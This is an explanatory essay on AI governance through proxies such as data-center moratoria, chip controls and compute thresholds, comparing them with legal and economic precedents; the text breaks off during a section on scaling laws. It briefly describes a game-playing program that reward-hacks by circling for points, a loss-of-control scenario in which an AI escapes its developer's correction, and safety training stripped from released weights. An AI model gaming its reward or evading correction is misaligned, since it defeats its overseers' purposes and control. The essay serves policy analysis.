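# Policies that restrict a proxy instead of the dangerous AI capability

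## What it means to regulate a proxy, and why governments do it

A proxy rule is a law or regulation that restricts one thing to control another. Legislators write such rules when they cannot easily observe what worries them but can observe something connected with it. Speed limits, minimum drinking ages and blood alcohol limits are all proxy rules. They are common in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because governments worry about what a computer program can do, and nobody can tell that by looking at the program.

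Suppose a legislature imposes a moratorium on building data centers, where companies train and run AI systems, to keep anyone from creating an AI system that could help an attacker shut down a power grid. A legislature might also want a moratorium because of electricity prices, water use or noise, but in this case it is restricting construction as a proxy for the software it fears. Restricting construction is practical because an inspector can visit a site, see how big the project is and stop the work without understanding any software. But most of what happens inside a data center has nothing to do with attacks on power grids, and a developer might create the dangerous system in an existing data center or in another country. Whether the moratorium achieves its purpose depends on how much creating such a system requires new data centers, and on how long that remains true.

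### Target, proxy and fit

The *target* of a policy is the danger its makers want to reduce. In AI policy, the target is usually a *dangerous capability*, meaning something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. The *proxy* is something observable that a rule restricts or measures instead of the target. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it covers harmless cases and *under-inclusive* when it leaves out harmful ones.

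Most rules prohibit some safe conduct and allow some dangerous conduct. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to limit driving to responsible people, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully and many adults do not. Similarly, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty road on a clear morning, but allows someone to drive at 50 in thick fog.

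Law students usually learn about this problem through an example from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an airplane. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and he noted that human invention keeps producing new doubtful cases. His opponent Lon Fuller replied with the example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that this example works only because the truck is clearly a vehicle, so the words of the rule cover it even though the reason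 for the rule probably does not. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's cases, in which a railway station forbids sleeping to keep homeless people from moving in, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is indisputably asleep, but is not trying to move in.

Vague wording and a badly chosen proxy are therefore separate problems. A longer definition of "vehicle" would settle whether roller skates count, but no definition of sleep would help the passenger. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour can also be a poor proxy, even though it is about as precise as a law can be.

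How well a rule fits also depends on its purpose. *The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with a version of the park example. If the only purpose is to keep diesel fumes away from visitors, the ban on vehicles is over-inclusive, because many vehicles emit no diesel fumes. If the purpose is to stop loud music, the same ban is under-inclusive, because people can carry in speakers. A data center moratorium could likewise fit a worry about the local electricity supply quite well and a worry about dangerous software badly, so an argument that it works for one purpose is no evidence that it works for the other.

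Officials do ignore rules to some extent when they misfire, but a rule that officials set aside whenever they think doing so would better serve its purpose is only advice. Schauer argues that a rule exists only to the extent that people follow it even when it gives the wrong answer, so any rule will fit some cases badly. He adds that it is easier to correct a rule on the spot when it covers too much than when it covers too little. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can easily admit a guide dog, but stretching the rule to exclude bears and pigs looks more like making a new one. When a police officer or a judge stretches a rule this way, it raises the question of who gave them the power to do so. Gaps in a proxy rule will therefore often stay open until the legislature closes them.

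### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

The Institute's term for the failure of a proxy rule, "governance misspecification", comes from AI engineering. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for points, which were easier to build into the training. The program scored best without ever finishing the course, by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly while it rammed other boats and occasionally caught fire.

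A legislature that writes a proxy rule is in much the same position as those researchers. It writes a text that approximates its purpose, and officials, courts and the people subject to the rule then turn that text into effects. *The governance misspecification problem* calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy and its effects fail to serve its purpose. A little over- or under-inclusiveness does not make a rule misspecified, since a good rule may have some of each.

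In 2011, Nevada's legislature passed the first US statute on driverless cars, but the statute was badly over-inclusive. It defined an autonomous vehicle partly by its use of artificial intelligence, which it defined as the use of computers to make a machine mimic human behavior. That definition covered automatic collision avoidance, which was already common in new cars. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

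The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had the opposite fault. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then pursued a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit, so it did not count as being in orbit. The two governments did not agree on a ban that covered it until 1979.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it because it targeted the wrong technology. The Act required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. Its drafters expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and they left recordings on computer hard drives out of the Act's definitions. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its music from a hard drive, a federal appeals court held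 that the Act did not apply.

The cases in the Institute's article were chosen to illustrate failure, so they show how a proxy can go wrong but not how often. The article also doesn't compare the failure rate of rules for new technology with that of other rules. It therefore doesn't show that proxy rules usually fail, and some, such as speed limits, do work.

### Why governments use proxies anyway

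A government can act on a proxy before anyone gets hurt. Where the law forbids possessing burglary tools, police can arrest someone carrying them before a break-in. This advantage is greater with AI. *The governance misspecification problem* stresses that even the creators of advanced systems understand their workings poorly. Developers largely learn what a system can do by testing it once it exists, but a limit on buildings or chips can take effect earlier.

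Proxies are also easier to enforce. A radar gun can show whether a car was going faster than 55 miles per hour, whereas proving that someone drove dangerously takes witnesses and argument. Proxies limit officials' discretion as well. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket only drivers who exceed 55 with one told to "ensure safe driving". The first officer has to establish only the driver's speed, while the second has to decide what safe driving is and can favor or persecute drivers in the process. Drivers benefit too, because they can read the limit on the sign and know whether they are complying.

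Some laws prohibit the harm itself. The standard example is Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act, the foundation of US competition law, which makes contracts in restraint of trade illegal. But American courts developed proxies when they had to apply it. For instance, a company that fixes prices is guilty whether or not its price-fixing restrained trade in the particular case.

The fullest defense of the practice, Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser's *Regulation by generalization* (2007), starts with the old suspicion that it is unjust to punish people for something harmless merely because it usually accompanies something harmful. New York once made it a crime to sell magazines without covers. Retailers could get a refund for an unsold copy by returning its cover and promising that they had destroyed the rest, so a coverless magazine on sale was almost certainly part of a fraud.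 In 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down because it presumed wrongdoing instead of requiring proof.

Schauer and Zeckhauser think the court was wrong. They argue that every trial relies on probabilities, since eyewitnesses make mistakes and "beyond a reasonable doubt" is less than certainty. Suppose that standard amounts to 99 percent, and that 99 percent of people who sell coverless magazines are committing fraud. The probability that a person convicted of selling one is a real wrongdoer is then 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. The proxy has nearly doubled the chance of punishing someone who did nothing truly wrong, from 1 percent to almost 2. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept this but argue that the extra error is of the same kind as the errors the law already tolerates, so a legislature should weigh it against the guilty people whom a direct rule would miss. They add that fair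 notice removes much of the unfairness. For example, travelers who carry more than $10,000 into or out of the United States must report it, a rule aimed at drug dealers and money launderers, and an honest traveler who knowingly ignores the rule will get little sympathy.

This argument answers the charge of injustice well, but it leaves much uncertain about whether a proxy rule will be effective, because the 99 percent figure describes how people behaved before they had a reason to avoid the proxy. The paper acknowledges this problem with the example of an inspector who fines factories for broken windows, on the theory that owners who neglect windows also neglect dangerous machines. An owner might replace the glass without fixing the machines. Similarly, drug couriers might respond to the cash rule by hiding their cash better.

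### When a proxy offense is worth having

Bystranowski and Mungan (2021) model this weighing in *Proxy Crimes*. They define a proxy crime as conduct that is harmless in itself and that a legislature punishes only to reduce the harm from some other activity. Drunk driving is not a proxy crime, because it is dangerous on average whatever else the driver does. Possessing burglary tools is a proxy crime that makes a later crime easier. Moving unreported cash across a border is one that typically follows a crime and helps the criminal enjoy the proceeds. A ban on gifts to public officials is the crime of bribery without the element that is hardest to prove, the exchange of favors. If dangerous AI is the legislature's only concern, building a data center most resembles possessing burglary tools, because the data center is an input to dangerous AI.

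In the model, a proxy offense is worth having if there is some severity of punishment *s* for which

$$\gamma\,[H(0)-(1-p)H(s)] \;>\; (1-\gamma)B(s)+(k+\sigma s)\,[\gamma c(s)+(1-\gamma)b(s)]$$

The left side is the harm that the offense averts, where γ is the share of people who are potential offenders, *H* is the average harm they do if nobody stops them, and *p* is the added chance that the police stop a crime before it happens. The right side is the cost, where *B* is the value of the innocent conduct that the law deters. Each punishment costs a fixed amount *k* plus an amount σ for every unit of severity, and *c* and *b* are the shares of offenders and of innocent people who are punished.

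On this account, a proxy offense is less likely to be worthwhile when it gives the police little power to prevent harm, when enforcement is expensive, and when few of the people who engage in the proxy conduct do so for criminal gain. It is also less worthwhile if each added unit of punishment costs a lot, if innocent people quickly give up the conduct as penalties rise, or if the harm barely falls. The paper's examples show how much depends on where a legislature draws the line. A ban on every tool that could help a burglar would let the police stop many burglars but would also threaten carpenters. Limiting the ban to tools that only burglars carry would spare carpenters but stop fewer burglaries. Cash reporting does fairly well because border officers search luggage anyway and an honest traveler loses only the time it takes to fill in a form.

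Bystranowski and Mungan also suggest exempting some of the innocent conduct that a proxy ban covers by letting the accused show that it was harmless. An official who accepted a gift could escape liability by producing evidence that nobody expected a favor in return. It makes sense to ask the official for this evidence because the official knows the circumstances far better than the prosecutor does.

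The model applies only partly to AI. In the model, each person is either an offender or law-abiding, whereas a single data center may store hospital records and train a dangerous system on the same day. The model also includes no numbers, and the paper calls for empirical work to find them. Still, it correctly places the burden of justification on the restriction. Harmless uses of computing almost certainly outnumber dangerous ones by a wide margin, so a rule that restricts computing in general is justified only if it prevents a great deal of harm.

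Any speed limit also regulates a proxy, so it is not enough to object that a limit on data centers regulates buildings when the danger lies in software. It is more useful to ask which proxies fail and when.

### The terms of AI policy

Modern AI systems run on specialized *chips*, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A *data center* houses thousands of these chips along with their power supply and cooling. People in the industry describe a data center's size in *megawatts* (millions of watts) because electricity often limits how many chips a site can run.

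A developer trains an AI system by feeding it vast amounts of text or other data and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the data well. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them usefully busy 40 percent of the time. In 100 days they perform about 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs 45 megawatts. Megawatts indicate how fast a site can compute, not the total it computes over time, so a site a third as large could do the same work in 300 days.

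After the main training run, developers usually do *post-training*, which is further training so that the system follows instructions, reasons through problems or uses other software. *Inference* is running the finished system to answer a question or do a task, and *inference compute* is the computation this uses. Many systems give better answers when they use more inference compute, so what a system can do depends partly on computation that happens after training.

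*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as researchers find better methods, while chips also get cheaper. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that these two trends together cut the cost of training a system to classify a well-known collection of images with 93 percent accuracy from about $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

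## Naming the danger and finding what it depends on

A legislature has to decide which danger it wants to prevent before it can judge a proxy. "Dangerous AI" is too vague, because nobody can work out what it depends on. A more useful description is "criminals with no special training use an AI system to shut down a regional power grid." This includes both a harm and a capability that would enable it, so the legislature can list everything that has to happen between the construction of a data center and the blackout.

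### The chain from input to harm

We can find what the blackout depends on by working backward from it. The criminals have to *use* an AI system against the grid, so they need *access* to one, through an account with its developer or a copy of their own. The system needs *surrounding software* that lets it run programs, read the results and try again, since a language model by itself only produces text. Running the system takes *inference* compute. Earlier, its developer did the *post-training*, which may have made it better at writing attack code or taught it to refuse such requests. The main *training* came before that. It took *chips*, which needed *land and power*.

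A government could step in at any of these points.

| Link | What a rule there might do |
|---|---|
| Land and power | Refuse building permits or grid connections |
| Chips | Limit who may buy them |
| Training | Cap the compute that goes into one model |
| Post-training | Require developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests |
| Inference | Make companies that rent out computing identify their customers |
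| Surrounding software | Forbid developers to connect a model to certain tools |
| Access | Forbid developers to publish a model or serve unvetted users |
| Use | Punish computer intrusion |
| Harm | Require grid operators to keep manual backups |

A government does not have to control every link, because breaking one completely would prevent the blackout by that route. But few rules break a link completely, and a restriction early in the chain can lose much of its effect before it reaches the danger. Suppose a shortage of buildings leaves a developer with 20 percent less computing than it planned. If it had meant to spend 60 percent on serving customers and 40 percent on training, it could cut the computing for customers by a third and still train exactly the model it intended. The 60 percent matches Google's estimate of the share of its machine-learning energy that went to inference (running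 trained models) from 2019 to 2021. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for regulating AI through its hardware, cites that estimate.

Rules that apply late in the chain avoid this loss and interfere less with harmless computing. Sastry and colleagues expect any regulation of the most advanced systems to include rules on how AI is used, but they argue that such rules cannot prevent the worst harms by themselves. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so officials would struggle to find every copy. Thieves might also take models that developers never meant to release. And once an AI system has designed a biological or digital virus, people can share the design without needing the system.

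### Different dangers depend on different links

Someone who wants a biological weapon might ask a general AI system to explain laboratory methods, or use a specialized model trained on biological data. A limit on large training runs would do little to restrict the specialized model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. The 2023 US executive order accounted for this by setting its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Restricting inference would work no better, because a few runs can be enough to get a useful prediction.

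Post-training offers some protection against general systems, but only while the developer keeps control of the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training produces. Meta invested in safety training for its Llama 2 Chat model and then published the weights. Researchers retrained the model on a single chip for $200, and it then answered the vast majority of their requests for harmful information. But anyone who wants the weapon must still obtain materials and work in a laboratory, and a government can police those steps without regulating computers.

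A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, with no laboratory stage, so the surrounding software and the supply of inference compute matter more. An attacker can have a system try one approach after another until something works. As Sastry and colleagues note, generating many answers with a smaller language model and choosing among them can match a larger model's performance, so an attacker without the best model might make up some of the difference by running a weaker one for longer. A cap on training compute would miss that attacker, but identity checks by companies that rent out computing might not, unless the attacker owned enough chips.

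Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, which could speed up the creation of more capable systems. It would probably happen inside the companies that already build the leading models, so rules about those companies' customers would hardly affect it. It would need a lot of computing power to run the automated researchers and their experiments. Sastry and colleagues observe that computing power arguably drives progress in methods too, because researchers with more of it can test more designs and scale up the ones that work. A shortage of chips would therefore hamper automated research for as long as the research continued, although better ideas might make up for some of the missing experiments.

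In a loss of control, an AI system pursues goals that its developer did not intend, and the developer cannot correct or stop it. This can happen without a malicious user. The risk may be greater before release, when a system running inside the company might be able to reach private code and its own weights. The risk depends on how the developer trains the system and what the surrounding software allows it to do.

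Loss of control is also the hardest danger to test for, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) bases its case for a worldwide limit on large training runs partly on that difficulty. It argues that tests of dangerous capabilities cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of, whereas a limit on training compute applies before anyone knows what a system can do. It calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy". The argument gives a good reason to act early, but it does not explain why the danger should begin at any particular amount of compute. The proposal also still relies partly on testing, because experts would use broad capability tests to help revise the limit.

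A freeze on data center construction might slow automated research somewhat but have almost no effect on a small biological model. A legislature worried about both will probably need more than one rule.

### What makes a good point of control

The best input to restrict is one that the danger cannot do without and that has few substitutes. Officials must also be able to detect it, count it and withhold it, which is easier if only a few suppliers make it. Sastry and colleagues call these properties detectability, quantifiability, excludability and supply chain concentration. An input can have all four and still be useless to regulate if the danger does not depend on it. For example, limiting the number of office chairs at AI companies would not reduce the danger, even though chairs are easy to count.

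The model for this kind of control is the control of fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. In practice, this material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope used in weapons, and a country has to raise that share to around 90 percent, usually by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors, and a country has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Even a country that knows how a bomb works needs one of these materials to build it, and because it can switch from one to the other, inspectors watch both. Weapon designs have spread more easily than the materials, and most countries that could understand a design have never built a weapon.

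Fissile material also does well on the practical tests. Detectors can pick up its radiation at a border, and inspectors can match that radiation to the material's precise composition. They can also weigh the material and measure its enrichment. Enrichment plants are large and expensive, and governments can use a plant's capacity to estimate a country's *breakout time*, the shortest time in which it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Fissile material scores lowest on concentration. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments control exports of nuclear equipment, oversees some goods that only 6 manufacturers make and others that as many as 59 make.

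The regime built on these properties includes export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and visits by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sastry and colleagues say it is part of the reason no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon. They add that it developed over decades, mostly in response to crises, and that North Korea still got around it, partly by buying through illegal networks.

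Smaller leaks are common, but few involve material that could be made into a nuclear weapon. Governments reported 4,626 incidents with nuclear or other radioactive material to the IAEA's trafficking database from 1993 to 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026). Thefts and attempted thefts made up 730 of them, and over half of the thefts happened during authorized transport. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives an earlier count of 290 cases of trafficking or malicious intent since 1993, of which 12 included enriched uranium and two included plutonium.

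The most serious current gap is in Iran, which has kept inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported, and it had also lost track of more than eight tonnes of less enriched material. The highly enriched stock is up to 60 percent pure. The agency's head told the Associated Press that with further enrichment it could supply as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Inspectors can measure uranium as easily as they could before the war, but only if a government lets them get near it.

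### Chips as a point of control

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the best place to regulate AI because the other things developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled people, are much harder to control. Anyone who has downloaded a data set or a paper describing an algorithm can easily copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled people are difficult to count in any useful way, and a free country cannot ration them. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and can do only a limited amount of work at a time. Whoever holds it can disconnect an unwelcome user, even one who rents it over the internet, as most AI developers did when the paper appeared.

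Chips are also easy to measure. Manufacturers publish how many operations each chip performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so a regulator who knows what chips a company owns can estimate what it could train. A rule can also be narrow, limiting AI chips for data centers without affecting phones, laptops or cars. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

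The chip supply chain was, if anything, more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' designs. It relied on machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for the main type of AI chip. A government with influence over any of these companies could affect the worldwide supply of computing, which is the basis of American controls on chip exports.

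This advantage may not last. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the dominance of a few manufacturers is coming to an end. Some proposals depend on new chips that would count their own operations and resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop these chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. By then, the manufacturers may have lost the dominance that makes these proposals workable.

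Chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also have more substitutes. A developer can use a larger number of weaker chips, or could in principle train a model on linked gaming hardware, although training would be slower and less efficient.

Chips differ most from uranium after a model has been trained. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear proliferation has no parallel to the release of a model's weights. A country that obtains a bomb design must still find the fissile material, but a person who obtains the weights can skip training, which is the step that required so many chips. Controlling chips can therefore affect who creates a powerful model, but it has much less effect on who runs a copy afterward.

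For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues recommend compute controls mainly where the danger comes from a small number of general models that take enormous amounts of computing to train. They add that a government could do more with compute than restrict it. It could require companies to report their chips and large training runs, which would tell it whom to inspect, or it could direct computing toward defensive research. The argument is strong for large general models but, as the paper acknowledges, would be much weaker as a defense of controlling chips to stop small biological models.

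### Buildings as a point of control

Data centers are even easier to find than chips. A large one can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to negotiate for permits and electricity. It is visible in satellite images, and a town council can refuse to approve it.

It is harder to tell what a data center is computing. Ansari notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling, and found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to hide it. An inspector could therefore measure power use precisely without knowing whether it was connected to a dangerous model.

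Buildings do worst on necessity and substitutes. Chips need power and cooling, but they don't need a particular building or a new one. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the organization Public Knowledge, makes this point in *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk essay against a proposed national moratorium. Purser calls such a moratorium a double-bank shot because it regulates buildings to restrict computing, and restricts computing to hold back capabilities. Purser thinks nuclear controls have worked fairly well because weapons programs need rare materials and have other chokepoints that governments can control. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber-optic cable and chips, and most of these are available in many places, so a developer who is denied one site can usually use another.

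Purser's objection is a good argument against treating a building like a stock of uranium, but it does not refute the case for controlling chips. In the same essay, Purser accepts that governments can limit the most advanced chips to some extent and recommends strong controls on exporting them. Companies also cannot replace a site instantly. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and a company that loses one that large has to find another site and the electricity for it. Restricting buildings could therefore cause a delay, which would be longer if suitable sites were scarce everywhere.

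### Correcting a harm at its source

Economists have a general argument for preferring rules near the end of the chain. Their *targeting principle* holds that a policy should correct a problem at its source. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati*, a profile of the trade economist, traces it to an article he wrote with V. K. Ramaswami in 1963. For example, a country may make less steel than it should because its steelmakers benefit other local firms, perhaps by training workers who later move to them. A tariff on foreign steel would encourage local production, but it would also make steel more expensive for everyone who buys it. A production subsidy would bring the same benefit without raising the price.

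Kopczuk (2003), in *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, showed that the principle holds very widely. The government should tax a polluting good by the amount of damage it does, then set its other taxes as though the pollution did not exist. The proof assumes that the government can tax the polluting good directly. Kopczuk warns that the conclusion may fail when people evade the tax or it is expensive to collect.

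Governments face this difficulty with cars. The ideal policy would tax every gram of pollution, but reliably measuring each car's emissions has been too expensive. In *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, Fullerton and West (2010) calculated how much of the ideal tax's benefit a government could get by taxing or subsidizing things it can observe. They matched 1,261 cars from a 1994 survey of American spending to models that California had tested for emissions. They then simulated how the cars' owners would change their driving and their choice of car under each policy, and searched for the tax rates that would do the most good after counting the cost to drivers.

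| Policy | Share of the ideal tax's benefit | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal tax on emissions | 100% | 43% |
| Gasoline tax with adjustments for a car's age and engine size | 71% | 32% |
| Gasoline tax alone | 62% | 29% |
| Subsidy for newer cars alone | 20% | 10% |
| Engine-size subsidy alone | 0.3% | 0.06% |

A tax of 29 cents a gallon achieved nearly two-thirds of what a perfect emissions tax would have done, even though it ignored how dirty each car was. It worked because pollution depends heavily on how far people drive, and driving farther in the same car takes more gasoline. Engine size was a nearly worthless proxy, even though a dealer can read it off a specification sheet. Larger engines pollute slightly more per mile, but they also burn more fuel, so driving costs more and people drive less. These effects almost cancel out, and the best policy based on engine size alone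 was a tiny subsidy for bigger engines.

The ideal tax did better than the gasoline tax because it pushed people with dirty cars to cut back most and let people with clean ones carry on. The average person drove more than under the gasoline tax, yet total pollution fell further. But the ideal tax's advantage over the best combination of proxies was worth only $3.57 per person per quarter. If measuring emissions cost more than that, the proxies would be the better policy. A proxy for dangerous AI might also be the better policy if a direct measure proved slow or expensive enough.

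Later work was less favorable to the gasoline tax. In *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2018) found that even the best gasoline tax would remove less than a third of the economic loss from car pollution. They concluded that such indirect taxes perform poorly when the harm, and people's response to the tax, vary a lot from case to case. The harm from computing varies enormously, since almost all computing is harmless and a little might be catastrophic.

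A partly effective policy also does more good against pollution than against a dangerous capability. Every gram of pollution that a gasoline tax prevents makes the air a little cleaner, so a policy that achieves 62 percent of the possible benefit is well worth having. A rule that prevented 62 percent of dangerous AI systems might do much less good, because developers could still create the rest, and thieves could copy any one of them.

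## Measuring how well the proxy tracks the danger

Once a legislature has named a danger and found an input that the danger depends on, it needs to know how well that input separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. *Compute thresholds*, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies, are a good example because several governments have adopted them and researchers have debated their accuracy in detail.

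### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What a developer above the threshold must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
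| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests |

Developers who cross any of these thresholds may still train their models, but they must supply information and, in the EU, take precautions.

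The EU threshold is a presumption that either the developer or the Commission can challenge. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer can avoid the duties the Act places on these models by showing that its own does not pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger from such models (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order developers to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement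 Phase Begins* (2026). EU lawmakers postponed many of the Act's other rules this year, but National Law Review reports that they kept the duties for the largest models on schedule.

The two state laws add a second test, based on revenue. Every developer above 10^26 operations has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. New York allows 72 hours. The New York law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It is meant to prevent incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,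 or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage such state laws, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's.

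All of these laws depend on someone counting the operations. Ansari points out that both the EU and the former US order relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Counting the errors

A threshold can cover a harmless model, which is a *false alarm*, or leave out a dangerous one, which is a *miss*. Any proxy rule can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and counting these errors lets us measure both.

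In an invented example, developers release 100 models in a year, and only ten of them could give real help to criminals who want to shut down a power grid. A compute threshold covers 20 of the 100 models, including six of the dangerous ones.

| Invented example | Covered | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 6 | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless | 14 (false alarms) | 76 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

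The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous models that the rule leaves out, here 4 of 10, or 40 percent. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless models that it covers, here 14 of 90, or about 16 percent. Readers can easily confuse this with the share of covered models that are harmless, which is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. An opponent of the rule could cite that 70 percent, and a supporter could reply, also truthfully, that the rule leaves about 84 percent of harmless models alone. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because the rule classifies 82 of the 100 models correctly, while a rule that covered nothing would classify 90 correctly.

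Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

| Invented threshold | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 10% | 40% |
| Middle | 6 of 10 | 14 of 90 | 40% | 16% |
| High | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 70% | 2% |

Which of the three thresholds is best depends on what the rule requires. If developers only have to send the government a report, catching three more dangerous models may justify covering 22 more harmless ones, so the low threshold looks better than the middle one. If the rule bans training the models it covers, the low threshold would stop 36 harmless projects.

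A legislature can also combine two tests. California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Requiring both spares some harmless models, but it can also miss more dangerous ones, because a company with revenue below the threshold, say $400 million, might train a model as dangerous as a larger company's. The EU imposes its duties on a model that exceeds the compute threshold *or* that the Commission designates. This can catch dangerous models that the threshold misses, though the Commission may also designate some harmless ones.

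Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars shows that a rule can catch almost everything it targets and still fail. The law also covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and driverless cars were extremely rare in 2011, so nearly every car it covered was a false positive. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that the law's requirements were so heavy that they would have effectively banned most new models. If the law had only required manufacturers to file a form, the same definition would have been merely a nuisance.

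Nobody can fill in the first table for real AI models with much confidence. Counting the misses would require testing the models that the rule leaves out, and the rule gives nobody a reason to test them. Each danger also needs its own table, since a model that is good at finding software flaws may do poorly on questions about biological viruses. Few error rates have been measured, so the case for or against a threshold rests mostly on reasons to expect errors.

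### Why compute is connected with capability

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its weights, also called parameters, when it is wrong. For the usual design, the training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of pieces of text the model trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when it corrects itself. A developer can therefore spend more compute by building a larger model, by giving it more text, or both. A larger model can store more patterns, and more text gives it more examples to learn them from.

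Researchers track the result with *log-perplexity*, also called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. In experiment after experiment, loss has fallen in a regular way as compute has grown. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws and often write them in a form like

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-b}$$

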